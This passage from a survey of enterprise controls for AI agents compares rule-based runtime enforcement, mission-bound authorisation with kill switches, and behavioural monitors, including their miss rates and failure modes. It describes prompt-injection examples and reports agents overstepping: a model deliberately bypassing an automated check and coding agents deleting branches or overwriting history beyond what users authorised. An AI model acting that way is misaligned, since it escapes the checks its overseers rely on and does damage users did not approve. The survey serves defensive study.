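| Rollback | Returns to an earlier point and reverses what it can | Delete a draft from the shared folder |

Modifying an action is probably the most useful of these and the easiest to misuse. In Tallam's definition, the agent receives the modified version as if it had been the original. An agent that doesn't know about the change may then tell the recipients that the report names every customer. Rollback depends most on other systems, and Tallam accepts that no system can unsend an email. The company therefore has to classify such actions as irreversible beforehand and authorise them explicitly.

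The evidence for the architecture is thin. Tallam built the part that makes decisions and found that each decision takes a few microseconds, but hasn't tested the full system on a benchmark with live agents.

### AgentSpec

Rule-based enforcement has been tested for other systems. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money, one rule requires the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. The other possible responses are to stop, run a predefined action, or have the model reconsider. The software hooks into LangChain, a common framework for building agents, and evaluates the rules before the action runs.

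Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and report that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe executions. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of those attempts. In two categories, the agent's code did not contain the flaw in question. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 attempts, or 91%. But when Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs, they let 58 through as harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

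In simulated household tasks, the agent completed no hazardous instructions in any of the ten categories when the rules were applied. Without them, it completed 79% of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things. The rules lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%, which seems an acceptable loss. Wang and colleagues report that the added delay was in the range of milliseconds.

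These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the authors wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. Their second experiment was fairer. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a sample of cases, and the authors tested them on the rest. Those rules caught 87% of the risky code but only 71% of the household hazards.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) lets the rules change during the task. In one example, a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be sent on Slack, so a language model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the model changes the policy to allow posting only to that account. One of the emails contains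 an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt and the agent finishes the summary.

An injection could also manipulate the model that proposes these changes. Shi and colleagues therefore pass each proposal to an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If the new policy permits nothing the old one forbade, it takes effect at once. If it permits more, somebody has to approve it. Only 6% of updates in their tests needed approval.

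On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

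As a worst case, Shi and colleagues had the simulated user approve every expansion in these tests, so the solver's guarantee prevented nothing. The improvement came from a policy-writing model that rarely proposed what the attacker wanted, and from a fixed check on each call. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the figure on AgentDojo fell to zero.

In Progent's main tests, both the agent and the policy writer were gpt-4o, which is now an old model. Without any defence, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 fell for far fewer attacks, only 6.8%, and Progent reduced that to 0.5%. Progent is also slower than a fixed rule, because a model has to consider policy updates as the agent gets new information. The version that users can add without changing the agent's code doesn't cover tools built into the agent.

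The AgentSpec and Progent results don't directly test whether rules about sequences catch leaks that other controls miss. AgentSpec's checks can read the history, but most of the published examples check one action and the current state. Progent's rules cover tool names and arguments, and the path matters only through the updates. The results support examining each call in detail, but a company might get some of the same benefit from very detailed tokens reissued at every step.

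### What newer work adds

Several systems from 2026 use rules about sequences of actions. *Sapien* (2026) has the company specify the permitted orders of tool calls, and allows a call only if the history plus that call could still begin a permitted sequence. Rules can also refer to values from earlier steps, for example by requiring the agent to email the same address it looked up. Some conditions are written in plain language, and a model judges whether they are met, which brings back some of the uncertainty that fixed rules are meant to avoid.

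*LEANGUARD* (2026) addresses possible bugs in the engine itself. It includes a computer-checked proof that the engine evaluates each rule exactly as the rule's formal meaning requires. The check happens when the company builds the policy, so it doesn't delay the agent. If data that a rule needs is missing or malformed, the evaluation fails and the system refuses the call. The proof doesn't show that the rules are the right ones, so a flawless engine will still let the agent send the customer list if no rule forbids it.

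Testing has also become more demanding. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, as if the model were completely compromised. This tests enforcement better than trying to trick the agent, because the control's success can't be due to the model's caution.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of checking a robot's actions only before they start. In 1,000 simulated trials, the system it proposes intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and rival systems that also filtered actions beforehand did equally well. When conditions changed during an action, only the system that kept monitoring detected any of the resulting violations, and it detected 61.3% of them.

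For office agents, the harder problem is finding suitable data. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replays recorded runs from the AgentDojo and STAC benchmarks to check whether they contain enough information to test rules that depend on history. It concludes that enforcing such rules requires reliable records of what happened and where data came from. A test of the quarterly report example would have to record which data the agent read and whether any of it reached the email. Without such records, the claim that only a path rule can stop the leak is supported mostly by the logic of the example.

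## The case for controlling the running session

In *AI Security*, a Cloud Security Alliance article, Kolhe (2026) imagines an auditor questioning a company about an agent that read customer data on day 45. The agent's task had ended on day 10, and the employee it worked for had left on day 30. The company can answer only that the token was valid for 90 days. By day 45 nobody had a reason for the agent to read anything, but a permissions check would have found nothing wrong because the token was genuine and the read was within its scope. A rule about the agent's earlier steps might also have missed the problem.

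Supporters of session control want an agent's authority to last only as long as the task it was granted for, and want someone to be able to end it sooner.

### Why a session outlives its purpose

Developers build agent sessions to survive interruptions. After a laptop closes or a server crashes, the program that runs the agent reloads the saved conversation, files, queue and tokens, and continues from the last checkpoint. Users want this because a restart could otherwise erase an hour of work. But the saved state that lets the work continue doesn't show whether anyone still wants it done.

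The difference between issuing credentials and controlling the running session rarely mattered with human users, because a person who no longer had a reason to do a task usually stopped doing it. Suppose a finance manager authorizes an agent to prepare the quarterly report, then leaves the company while the agent is waiting for the accounts to close. The personnel department removes her login, but the agent's files and queue remain intact. When the accounts close, the agent prepares the report on behalf of someone who no longer has any authority.

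Token expiry is a partial safeguard, because the agent has to go back to the OAuth server for a new token. In an ordinary setup, however, the server accepts a refresh token without checking the task. A sub-agent that starts inside the same session may use its parent's open connections and stored tokens without requesting a new token, so no server can refuse the delegation.

### A record of the approved task

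In *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, McGuinness (2026) proposes a separate record of the approved task, which he calls a mission. The OAuth server keeps it, and neither the session nor a token can change it. His example is an agent that reconciles invoices.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Reconcile the third quarter's invoices |
| Authority | Read invoices issued from July to September; write journal entries of up to $500 |
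| Delegation | Sub-agents may read invoices, at most two levels down; they may not write entries |
| Parties | The user, the person who approved the task (here the same user) and the agent |
| State | Active |
| Dates | Approved 15 October 2026; expires 31 December 2026 |
| Fingerprints | Hashes of the task and of the authority, which reveal later tampering |

Only the mission's state can change after approval. It starts as active and can change permanently to revoked or expired. The server checks the state whenever it issues, renews or exchanges a token, and refuses unless the mission is active. The user, the approver or an administrator can revoke the mission without holding any of its tokens, which stops the agent and every sub-agent with a token under that mission from renewing.

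In the example, the agent might reconcile the invoices in an afternoon, but the mission stays active for 77 days unless somebody revokes it, because the basic design has no state for finished work. McGuinness leaves a "complete" operation to an optional companion document. Without that operation, authority lasts until a date somebody guessed at the start, which is the problem the record is meant to fix.

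A mandate service takes the same idea further by both holding the mission records and determining when a mission has ended. Other business systems report events to it, such as the manager leaving or a ticket closing, and it compares them with the ending conditions in the record. Before the agent's program resumes a session, retries a step or starts a sub-agent, it checks with the service that the mission is still active and that the next step falls within it. If either check fails, the program cancels the queue and interrupts the sub-agents. The saved files remain, so work can restart under a new approval. The tokens may still be valid for a few minutes, but the program no longer uses them.

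*AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement in a different protocol. The agent proposes a mission, an authority approves it and may add to it, and the authority's record then informs every later authorisation. Each design has a single author, and neither is a standard. That version of Hardt's draft expired on 4 October 2026.

### How other services find out

A mandate service can stop a program that checks with it, but a thief who has copied the token won't check. The services that accept the token also need to be notified when the mission has ended.

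Services can wait for the token to expire. McGuinness uses a lifetime of 300 seconds in his example, and a token already issued keeps working until then. A service can find out sooner through token introspection, which means sending the token to the OAuth server to check whether it is still valid. In McGuinness's version, the server returns "active" only if both the token and the mission are valid. If the mission has ended, the response gives that as the reason, so the service can tell a cancelled mission from a faulty token. Introspection is optional in his design, and each check adds a request to the OAuth server. A service that saves each response for 30 seconds sends fewer requests, but it may accept calls from a cancelled mission for up to 30 seconds.

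With shared signals, the identity system notifies services without being asked. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework (SSF) defines how one system delivers messages about security events to others. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the messages about changes to a session, such as its revocation. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID CAEP 1.0* describes receivers using these messages to reduce access for "human or robotic users", so the standard can in principle cover agents.

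CAEP fits agent sessions imperfectly, because a revoked session in CAEP is usually a login session, and the program running the agent may not subscribe to the messages. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) covers revoked sessions, changed credentials, and devices that start or stop complying with company rules. None of these events means that a user has withdrawn approval for a report. McGuinness specifies messages about missions in a separate, optional companion document.

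The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the two underlying standards, SSF and CAEP, as final specifications on 16 September 2025. A month later, developers tested their products against the final versions for the first time (OpenID Foundation, *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP*, 2025). The interoperability profile, which sets the options so that products from different makers work together, is not finished. It went out for public review in July 2026, but on 15 September the working group agreed to revise it in response to reviewers' comments and restart the review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026). The new reviews take 15 days and then 60, so approval before December seems unlikely.

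*Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) lists Google, Apple, IBM, Jamf, Okta and SailPoint among the adopters. Tulshibagwale was then chief technology officer of SGNL, an identity company that has also adopted the standards. A company may count as an adopter if one of its products sends these messages, so the list doesn't show how many organisations could use them to stop an agent.

### How much an agent does after the decision to stop

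Suppose an agent takes one action a second and its tokens last 15 minutes. The company decides to stop it at an arbitrary moment and blocks renewal. On average, the current token has half its life left:

7.5 minutes × 60 seconds × 1 action a second = 450 actions

In the worst case, the token has just been issued and the agent takes 900 more actions. With five-minute tokens, the average falls to 150. If an enforcement point checks the mission's state before every action, only the actions already in flight go through, which is about two if each action takes two seconds.

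An agent with several tokens usually keeps some access for longer than an agent with one, because the tokens expire at different times. With three 15-minute tokens issued independently, the last one to expire has an average of 11.25 minutes left.

These figures count only the time after the decision to stop the agent. Under either design, the agent also keeps working before that decision, while someone or something has yet to notice that it should stop.

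| Time to detection | Actions before the decision | Total with a 15-minute token | Total with a check on every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 450 | 2 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 510 | 62 |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 1,050 | 602 |
| 1 day | 86,400 | 86,850 | 86,402 |

Checking every action prevents about 43% of the total if detection takes ten minutes, but about 0.5% if it takes a day. A fast stop is therefore most useful when the company learns of the problem at once. This is the case for the events this view is mainly concerned with, because the company knows immediately when a manager withdraws her approval or a personnel system closes her account.

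One action a second is fast for an agent that calls a model before each step. At one action every ten seconds, the 450 actions become 45, though ten such agents would together still take 450. Counting actions also gives them equal weight, and a single payment may matter more than hundreds of database reads.

### Ways to intervene

The company doesn't always have to end the task. If the report agent starts reading far more customer records than the report needs, the company could restrict it to reading totals. But a token already issued keeps its old scope, so narrowing permissions takes as long as revocation unless the services check each call. McGuinness's design fixes a mission's authority at approval, so narrowing the whole task means revoking the mission and approving a smaller one.

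Fresh authentication makes the finance manager sign in again before the agent continues. This helps if somebody has stolen her login session, and it also stops the agent if she has left the company and can no longer sign in. Asking the agent to authenticate again achieves much less, because an agent following an injected instruction still has valid credentials. Signing in also doesn't show that the manager still wants the report. Forced approval addresses this by holding the next step until she agrees to it, but its value depends on how carefully she reviews that step.

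A pause preserves the work while somebody investigates, but it requires a good deal of bookkeeping. The program has to freeze the queue and the sub-agents, then check that the approval, permissions and data are still current before it resumes. Standards writers have been wary of pauses. At a January 2025 meeting of the OAuth working group of the IETF, the internet's main standards body, one participant said that many enterprise systems avoid a "suspended" status for certificates because it is too complex, and another advised defining only the statuses that were absolutely needed (IETF, 2025). McGuinness's basic design also has no suspended state, though an optional extension adds one.

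Termination cancels the queue, ends the agent's processes and revokes its tokens, and the company loses whatever the agent hadn't saved. In a rollback, the company then tries to reverse what the agent did, which usually takes new actions, such as a correcting entry in the ledger. Those actions need their own permissions, and since the agent's tokens have just been revoked, a person or another program has to perform the actions.

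### A kill switch and four layers of containment

Oswal and Cadeddu include a kill switch in the system described in the previous section. The system checks the switch during every authorisation, so it refuses a stopped agent's next action without waiting for a credential to expire. The check delays every action by every agent, so it has to be very fast. They also say that operators hesitate to use a slow switch. As with the system's other decisions, an agent that holds its own keys could ignore the refusal.

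Other security specialists advise cutting off the agent at four layers simultaneously. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on their guidance. Gee Rittenhouse and three other specialists at Amazon Web Services (AWS) wrote it with Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. The right-hand column applies their containment plan to the report agent.

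| Containment step | Effect on the report agent |
|---|---|
| Revoke credentials and suspend sessions | It can't renew its tokens or start new work |
| Block outgoing network traffic | It can't reach an outside server, even with a token that still works |
| Disable tools and freeze the agent's state | Its queue stops, and investigators can see what it was about to do |
| Restrict data and increase logging | Customer records are closed to it, and any further attempts leave a trace |

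The layers partly make up for one another's delays. For example, a token may work for another five minutes, but the agent can't use it to send customer records outside if the network block is already in place.

The guidance also recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent automatically when it crosses a threshold. They don't wait for a person to confirm, because an agent won't stop to reconsider after a warning as a person might. The guidance measures progress in "attack surface minutes", which count how long a weakness remains exploitable before controls contain it. An agent that acts once a second can take 60 actions in each of those minutes. Rittenhouse and Johnson consider containment necessary when something goes wrong, but they would start with a check on each tool call that refuses anything not expressly allowed, which they rank as the most critical pattern for agent security.

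### What is left after a stop

Stopping the main agent may leave its sub-agents running, perhaps on other machines and with their own queues. If they share the parent's token, the company can't revoke one sub-agent's access without cutting off the rest. McGuinness requires each sub-agent's token to work only with that sub-agent's key, while all the tokens refer to the same mission. A company can then stop one sub-agent or the whole group, although tokens already issued work until they expire or a service checks whether they are still valid. Tokens that another company issued under the mission are harder to track because the original server can't see them.

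Queued jobs may no longer depend on the agent. If it has scheduled the report email for eight o'clock tomorrow, the mail service will send it without any further action from the agent. Many databases check a login only when a connection opens, so a cached connection can keep accepting queries after the token is revoked. The agent may also have created a new API key or an email-forwarding rule, either of which can outlast the session.

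Stopping an agent can leave a change half finished. Within one database, the software normally cancels an incomplete transaction, but a task that spans several systems has no such protection. The invoice agent might have adjusted the ledger but not yet told the supplier, and somebody then has to finish the job or reverse the adjustment. It can be safer to let the agent complete both steps before stopping it, provided the company trusts it to do so. If an attacker controls the agent, the company should stop it at once and have people repair the records later.

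An enforcement point has to check the mission's state immediately before the agent takes an action that nobody can reverse, such as sending an email or making some payments. If the manager has withdrawn her approval, finding out even a second after the agent acts is too late.

### False stops, outages and misuse of the switch

An automatic stop will sometimes halt an agent that was doing nothing wrong. Supporters reply that a false stop is visible. When a report is late, somebody notices and restarts the work, whereas an agent that keeps running after its approval has ended leaves logs that look normal. This is a fair answer for agents that prepare reports or invoices. It is less convincing for an agent that defends a network, because an attacker could trigger a false alarm on purpose to disable it. In both cases, pausing one task instead of ending every task limits the damage.

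Checking every action also makes agents depend on the monitoring system being available. Oswal and Cadeddu accept that if their system is unreachable it should refuse everything, which stops every agent it governs. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. One compromise is to halt only consequential actions and let reversible, low-risk work continue for a short time on the last known answer. This reintroduces some of the delay, but only where the company can tolerate it.

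An intruder or a disgruntled employee could use the switch to halt all the company's agents, or to quietly restart one that a colleague had stopped. The usual protections are to limit who can use it, log each use, and require two people for the most serious decisions. Requiring two people for every stop would be a mistake, because an agent that takes one action a second would take another 300 during a five-minute wait for the second person. It seems better to let anyone on duty stop a single task, and to require two people to stop everything or to restart a task stopped for security reasons.

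In practice, the people who run the login system seldom know that a purchasing project has been cancelled. Somebody has to connect the purchasing system to the mandate service and define which purchasing events end which missions. Otherwise, the company has to rely on an expiry date.

### How quickly companies can stop an agent

Good public figures on stopping a running agent are hard to find, and the closest ones concern neglected credentials. Kolhe reports that 51% of organisations have no formal process for revoking long-lived secrets, and cites OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, for the finding that credentials are removed an average of 47 days after they are no longer needed. Both figures warrant caution because Kolhe gives them secondhand and leads product strategy for Okta's AI agent business, which sells a remedy. They also don't measure emergency response,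 since a company with no revocation process might still be able to switch off a server in a minute.

Even so, 47 days is about 9,000 times as long as 7.5 minutes. If the 47-day figure is even roughly right, many companies would gain much more from noticing that a task has finished than from shortening token lifetimes by a few minutes.

A kill switch could be broken without its owners finding out until they need it. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a similar failure in their own system, where a component meant to verify records checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. A company can test its switch by giving an agent a harmless task with a sub-agent, an open database connection and a scheduled email, then pressing the switch and timing how long the task's last effect takes to appear.

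## The case for watching behaviour

People have to write a token's scope, a rule about email or a mission's ending conditions in advance, so these controls work best on problems that somebody foresaw. Supporters of monitoring argue that nobody can foresee enough of them. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), agents work too flexibly for anyone to list every way they might fail, and thorough testing of long tasks costs too much for most companies. Someone therefore has to judge an agent's work as it happens. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, add that any written list of forbidden outcomes will be incomplete, because nobody can know all the harmful aims in advance.

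An agent can also do harm with permissions it needs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent tried to delete them from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. Developers routinely delete both, so a narrower credential would interfere with ordinary work. Whether the deletion is harmful depends on what she meant, and the only evidence of that is in the conversation. Companies have a similar problem with employees who misuse valid access. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports that Amanda Walker of Google described agents as an insider risk operating at machine speed.

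The best practical support comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, a model trained to work alone for very long periods did unwanted things that the company's tests had not covered. Because OpenAI was watching the model's behaviour, it could pause access, turn the failures into new tests and add a monitor before letting staff use the model again.

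### What a monitor can see

| Record | What it might show about the report agent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and user messages | The finance manager asked for totals only | What the agent then did |
| Tool calls and their parameters | The agent requested 40,000 customer records | What came back |
| Tool results | A competitor's page contained a hidden instruction | Whether the agent followed it |
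| Network traffic | The agent's code contacted an unknown server | The contents, if encrypted |
| Reasoning text | The agent planned to include customer names | Anything the model didn't write down |

The SANS and AWS specialists advise companies to record every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision (reported by Help Net Security). Cruder signals also help, such as unexpectedly heavy use of computing power, which IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* mentions as a sign that an agent needs review.

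In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) measured how much the contents of the log matter. He trained detectors on 605 normal sessions and 3,797 sessions in which an attacker had altered the tool calls, the results or both. A detector that used only metadata, mainly tool names and response lengths, scored 0.64, meaning it would rate a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one 64% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. With the text of the calls and responses, the score rose to 0.89, and a simpler type of classifier reached 0.975. Zavrak attributes this to the attacks changing what a call contains while leaving the pattern of calls largely unchanged. However, the attacked sessions all came from one language model and the normal ones from eight, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise that model.

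### Ways of judging the record

The simplest monitor applies fixed rules, such as an alert when the report agent reads more than 1,000 customer records. Fixed rules are predictable and take little compute, but they can raise many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that caught most attacks in recorded runs but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

Another method is to learn an agent's normal behaviour, called a baseline, and flag departures from it. Detection systems built for human users don't transfer well, because they treat some normal agent behaviour as suspicious, such as a coding agent running many processes at once. The SANS and AWS guidance therefore tells companies to collect at least 30 days of data before tuning their detection rules, starting with the highest-risk agents. AWS's *Agentic security* recommends "living baselines" that adapt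 as agents change, and promotes an AWS product for the purpose. A baseline that adapts can also come to treat gradual changes as normal. If the report agent reads 5% more customer records each week, every week looks much like the one before, but after a year it is reading more than twelve times as many.

A second language model can instead read the sequence of actions and judge whether it is leading to harm. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 such monitors and variants on about 6,200 transcripts, most of which a model wrote or completed while also simulating the tools. Some runs contained a prompt injection, and in others the user's harmful goal emerged over several requests. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99 on the injections and 0.95 on the gradual cases, on the same kind of scale as Zavrak's. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on the injections,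 barely better than guessing.

General-purpose models may not be the best choice for monitoring agents. *TrajAD* (2026) reports that they struggle to tell faulty runs from normal ones, and proposes a specially trained monitor that halts the agent before its next step. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for false successes, in which an agent claims to have finished a task it hasn't. When each system could flag 10% of runs for human review, a small classifier based on word frequencies found 72% of the false successes and the best model judge found 13%. The classifier took about a millisecond per run and the judge about four seconds. Half of the classifier's flags were wrong, and the paper recommends it only for choosing which runs people should review.

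People usually make the final judgement on what the automated methods flag. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reviewers who see only rare anomalies may lose their sense of what normal work looks like. The warning rests on an analogy with industrial control rooms, and nobody has measured the effect in people who review software agents.

### Guardian agents

The research firm Gartner groups many of these products under the name "guardian agents", which it defines as AI-based technologies that support trustworthy and secure interactions with AI (Gartner, 2025). It describes three uses. Reviewers check what an AI system has written, monitors track actions so that a person or another system can follow up, and protectors adjust or block actions and permissions during the work. A product sold as a guardian agent might therefore only monitor actions, or it might also make runtime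 authorisation decisions.

Gartner expects guardian agents to take 10–15% of the market for agentic AI by 2030. IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) reports that Gartner puts current spending on them at less than 1% of companies' agentic AI budgets and expects 5–7% by 2028. These forecasts are about sales and don't show that the products work. Gartner also warns that guardian agents can introduce errors and vulnerabilities, so companies need to monitor them in real time and keep tamper-proof logs of what they do.

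### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Claude Code used to ask the user by default to approve commands and file changes. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a separate model makes the decisions. Many harmless actions never reach it, because a fixed list lets through file reads and searches, and edits inside the project pass because the user can review them later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast check that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the fast check objects, the model considers the action again and reasons about it at length. Anthropic published these results:

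| Test set | Error measured | Fast check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt by the agent to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. The 17% figure is the most relevant because the actions were real, but with only 52 of them, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

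In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but misread the user as having consented. In one case, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A clear record of what the user approved, like the mission in McGuinness's design, might fix that problem, but a better detector of dangerous commands wouldn't.

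Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds results from outside testers. In one study, 1,053 paid participants each saw one planted dangerous command. The monitor blocked 937 of these commands (89%), far more than the participants did. The safety company Apollo Research also attacked the monitor with synthetic cases, some of which Anthropic had never seen. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Miss rates across all these tests range from 5.7% to 17%, with the highest on the real cases, so they depend heavily on the test set.

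A prompt injection test by Trajectory Labs gives little evidence of how much auto mode protects Claude models. None of the 720 attack attempts succeeded with auto mode on, but without it, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or less than one in 720, so the monitor had almost nothing to stop. The test is more informative about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose automatic review mode cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since released a new version of the review.

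Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, that about 10% of sessions on one team at the software company Gusto included a block. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the monitor is useful, but the blocks could also be mistakes. If the 0.4% false-alarm rate held at Gusto, a session with 26 checked actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

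OpenAI gives much less detail. Its monitor reads a whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a few situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low-severity. It gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate, and notes that the model didn't always repeat its original misbehaviour in the replay. Both companies are reporting on their own systems and sell the agents concerned.

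### Few harmful actions, many alerts

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

10 × 0.9 = 9 true alerts

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about 34 hours of work a day.

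One remedy is to pass each alert to a slower, more careful check. In Anthropic's tests, this second stage dismissed about 95% of the false alarms and kept about 89% of the true ones. Another remedy is to monitor only the actions that can do serious damage, such as payments, deletions and external email. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who built a system that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and referred any sensitive ones to a person. The table applies similar figures to the example, assuming that the second stage dismisses 95% of false alarms and keeps 90% of true ones, and that the riskiest 100,000 actions include nine of the 10 harmful ones.

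| Design | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check on every action | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two stages on every action | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
| One check on risky actions only | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Two stages on risky actions only | 7.3 | 5 | 59% |

The last design produces about 12 alerts a day, which one person could investigate properly. It also lets through 2.7 harmful actions a day instead of one. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because harmless payments and deletions look more suspicious than harmless file reads and would set off more false alarms.

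ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail* describes Gartner's version of this idea, which sorts whole agents instead of single actions. Agents that only read data get light controls such as usage logs, and agents that act on their own get continuous monitoring.

The consequences of false alarms matter as much as their number. At Anthropic's 0.4% rate, a million checked actions would produce about 4,000 false alarms, far too many for people to review. But auto mode sends most blocks back to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the work. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This suits coding, where there is often a safer command, but the report agent may have no other way to deliver its report.

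Published test results can hide the problem because harmful runs are much more common in tests than in real use. Half of the false-success classifier's flags were right, but its figures imply that about 7% of the runs it was tested on were false successes. If the true share were one in 1,000, only about one flag in 75 would be right. Pramod and colleagues report how much misuse a monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, a measure that doesn't depend on how common misuse is. But their rate is 10%, so a company with 10,000 harmless runs a day could get 1,000 false alarms.

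Misses are harder to count than false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends reviewing a sample of unflagged cases, which works well for common failures. But in the example, the first monitor misses one harmful action a day among roughly a million unflagged ones. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of them every day would find a miss about once every three years. For rare harms, a company has to plant test cases, as Apollo Research did.

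### Alerts after the harm

Pramod and colleagues describe a run in which an agent drafts an email meant to steal passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alert at message 1 would interrupt work that is still harmless, and an alert at message 71 would be too late. They therefore count a monitor as successful only if its first alert comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and before it completes the harmful goal. By this measure, every monitor did poorly on the gradual cases, including monitors that had scored 0.95 on the usual measures, which give full credit for alerts that come too early or too late to be useful.

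In the injection cases, commitment and completion were typically two messages apart, so a person would rarely have time to respond. Zavrak's detector evaluates a session only after it has ended, so it isn't designed to prevent harm.

Supporters can reply that the monitor should run before each action, as Anthropic's does. It can then prevent harm that no written rule covers, but it becomes a form of runtime authorisation in which a model makes the decision. The company also gives up the consistency that Kaptein and colleagues value in fixed rules, which always produce the same decision for the same input.

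### Unfamiliar tasks

A 30-day baseline for the report agent would contain at most one quarterly report, and possibly none. The next report would look abnormal because the agent seldom prepares one. Zavrak's results show a related weakness. His metadata detector scored 0.90 when the test sessions came from the same tasks as the training sessions, but only 0.64 on new tasks. Much of its score on familiar tasks came from memorising which tools each task used. The content-based detector fell less, from 0.99 to 0.89.

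The riskiest agents are also running while the company collects its 30 days of data, and if one of them is already misbehaving, the baseline will include its misbehaviour as normal. The SANS and AWS paper relies on refusing unlisted tool calls by default during this period, so monitoring depends on another control at first. A monitor that compares actions with the user's request doesn't need data from past runs, so it should handle an unfamiliar task better.

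### Reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads it may detect a plan before any action reveals it. OpenAI reports that its long-running model deliberately bypassed an automated check and stated this in its reasoning. But a model may leave out its real reasons or give plausible reasons for a bad action.

Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the record its monitor reviews, so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to approve something. It also removes tool results, because they can contain injected instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the monitor did worse on overeager actions. The strongest model judge in the false-success study also wasn't shown the agent's closing message. Anthropic considers monitoring the agent's reasoning a useful addition, since it could expose a harmful intention behind actions that look innocent.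 It is probably safest to use reasoning text only to raise alarms, not to cancel them.

### The privacy cost of full logs

A complete log of the report agent's work contains every customer record the agent read, along with the finance manager's messages and any password that appeared in a tool result. If the company keeps these logs in storage that nobody can alter, it can't easily delete a customer's data from them. Storing many agents' logs in one place also means that a single theft could expose more than any one agent could leak.

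Keeping only metadata would protect privacy much better, but in Zavrak's tests it also removed most of the ability to detect attacks. Anthropic's design offers a possible compromise. Its monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the tool results, which would contain most of the customer records. Investigators may still need those results after a leak to find out whose data the agent had accessed. A company could store them separately for a short time, restrict access to a few people, and keep only sensitivity labels for longer.

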